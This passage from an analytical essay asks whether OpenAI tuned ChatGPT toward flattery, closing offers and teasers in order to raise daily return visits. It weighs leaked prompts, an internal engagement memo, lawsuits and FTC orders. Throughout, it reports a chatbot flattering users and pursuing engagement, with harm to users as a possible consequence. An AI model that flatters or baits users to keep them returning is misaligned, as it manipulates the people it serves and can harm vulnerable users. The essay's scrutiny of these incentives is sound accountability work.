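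So a company that tracked its number of daily users would have more reason to like opening praise than closing offers. This fits what is known about ChatGPT in August 2025, when the leaked prompt banned closing offers and OpenAI then brought back "Good question". But a company responding to two separate complaints, one about needless questions and one about coldness, could equally have made those changes. It is harder to tell whether a company tracking daily users would like teasers, since the promise of a secret might bring people back the next day or irritate them so much that they leave.

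A company can also optimize for return visits without rewarding them in training. OpenAI's list of reward signals doesn't include return visits, although it ends with "and so on". But OpenAI considers usage patterns when it tests candidate models on users. If it makes several versions that differ partly by accident and releases the one that people return to most, it will favour whatever brought them back. By May 2025 it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so even a slight preference in each update could have added up.

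In that case OpenAI would have intended the return visits, but because of the problem of closeness, it is unclear whether OpenAI would also have intended the flattery. What OpenAI could have foreseen is a separate question. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told the New York Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back "presented risks", and that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

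### Targets, lawsuits and orders

Internal records are better evidence of intent than public statements because people write them to get work done, not to reassure anyone. Little internal material about flattery is public, and most of what is public comes from journalists.

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the New York Times that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the product each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial inside OpenAI, where some researchers did not see why it mattered. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said OpenAI tracks return visits as a sign of usefulness. The company describes its aim as "healthy engagement".

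Four unnamed employees with access to OpenAI's Slack said that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025. He wrote that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

If this is accurate, OpenAI had an engagement target two months after telling the public that it didn't want to hold people's attention. The target is consistent with the letter of the August statement, which disclaimed time spent and clicks but acknowledged return visits, though it is harder to reconcile with the statement's spirit. Turley was reportedly worried that a less flattering model was unpopular, and a team with ten weeks to win more daily users would have been tempted to make it more agreeable. But the memo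 as reported contains no instruction to flatter users, and a team could also have pursued the 5% with faster replies or better search.

Lawsuits may eventually produce more evidence. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he died. A complaint contains allegations, and the family's lawyers have every reason to interpret the company's motives harshly. Documents that a court can compel OpenAI to hand over are much stronger evidence, but the public sees them only if someone files them openly or shows them at trial. The most useful would be the results of the HH test and the messages in the Slack channel on sycophancy.

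In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies but not Anthropic, to explain how they run chatbots that act as companions, including how they make money from engagement and test for harm. A company that lies to the FTC risks legal penalties, so its answers deserve more trust than a blog post. But the FTC normally keeps individual answers confidential and publishes a general report, which can take years. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and reported on them in September 2024.

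OpenAI and the New York Times have both described HH in detail, but neither reports how much more often people returned to it, or whether they returned because of its compliments, its eagerness to continue or its better memory. OpenAI could find out by comparing versions of ChatGPT that differ only in whether they make closing offers, and then versions that differ only in whether they praise the user's question. It may already have done so. If it found that the offers raised usage and kept them for that reason, then they are intended to raise usage. OpenAI would have a better answer to its critics than any it has published if it removed the offers despite that finding.
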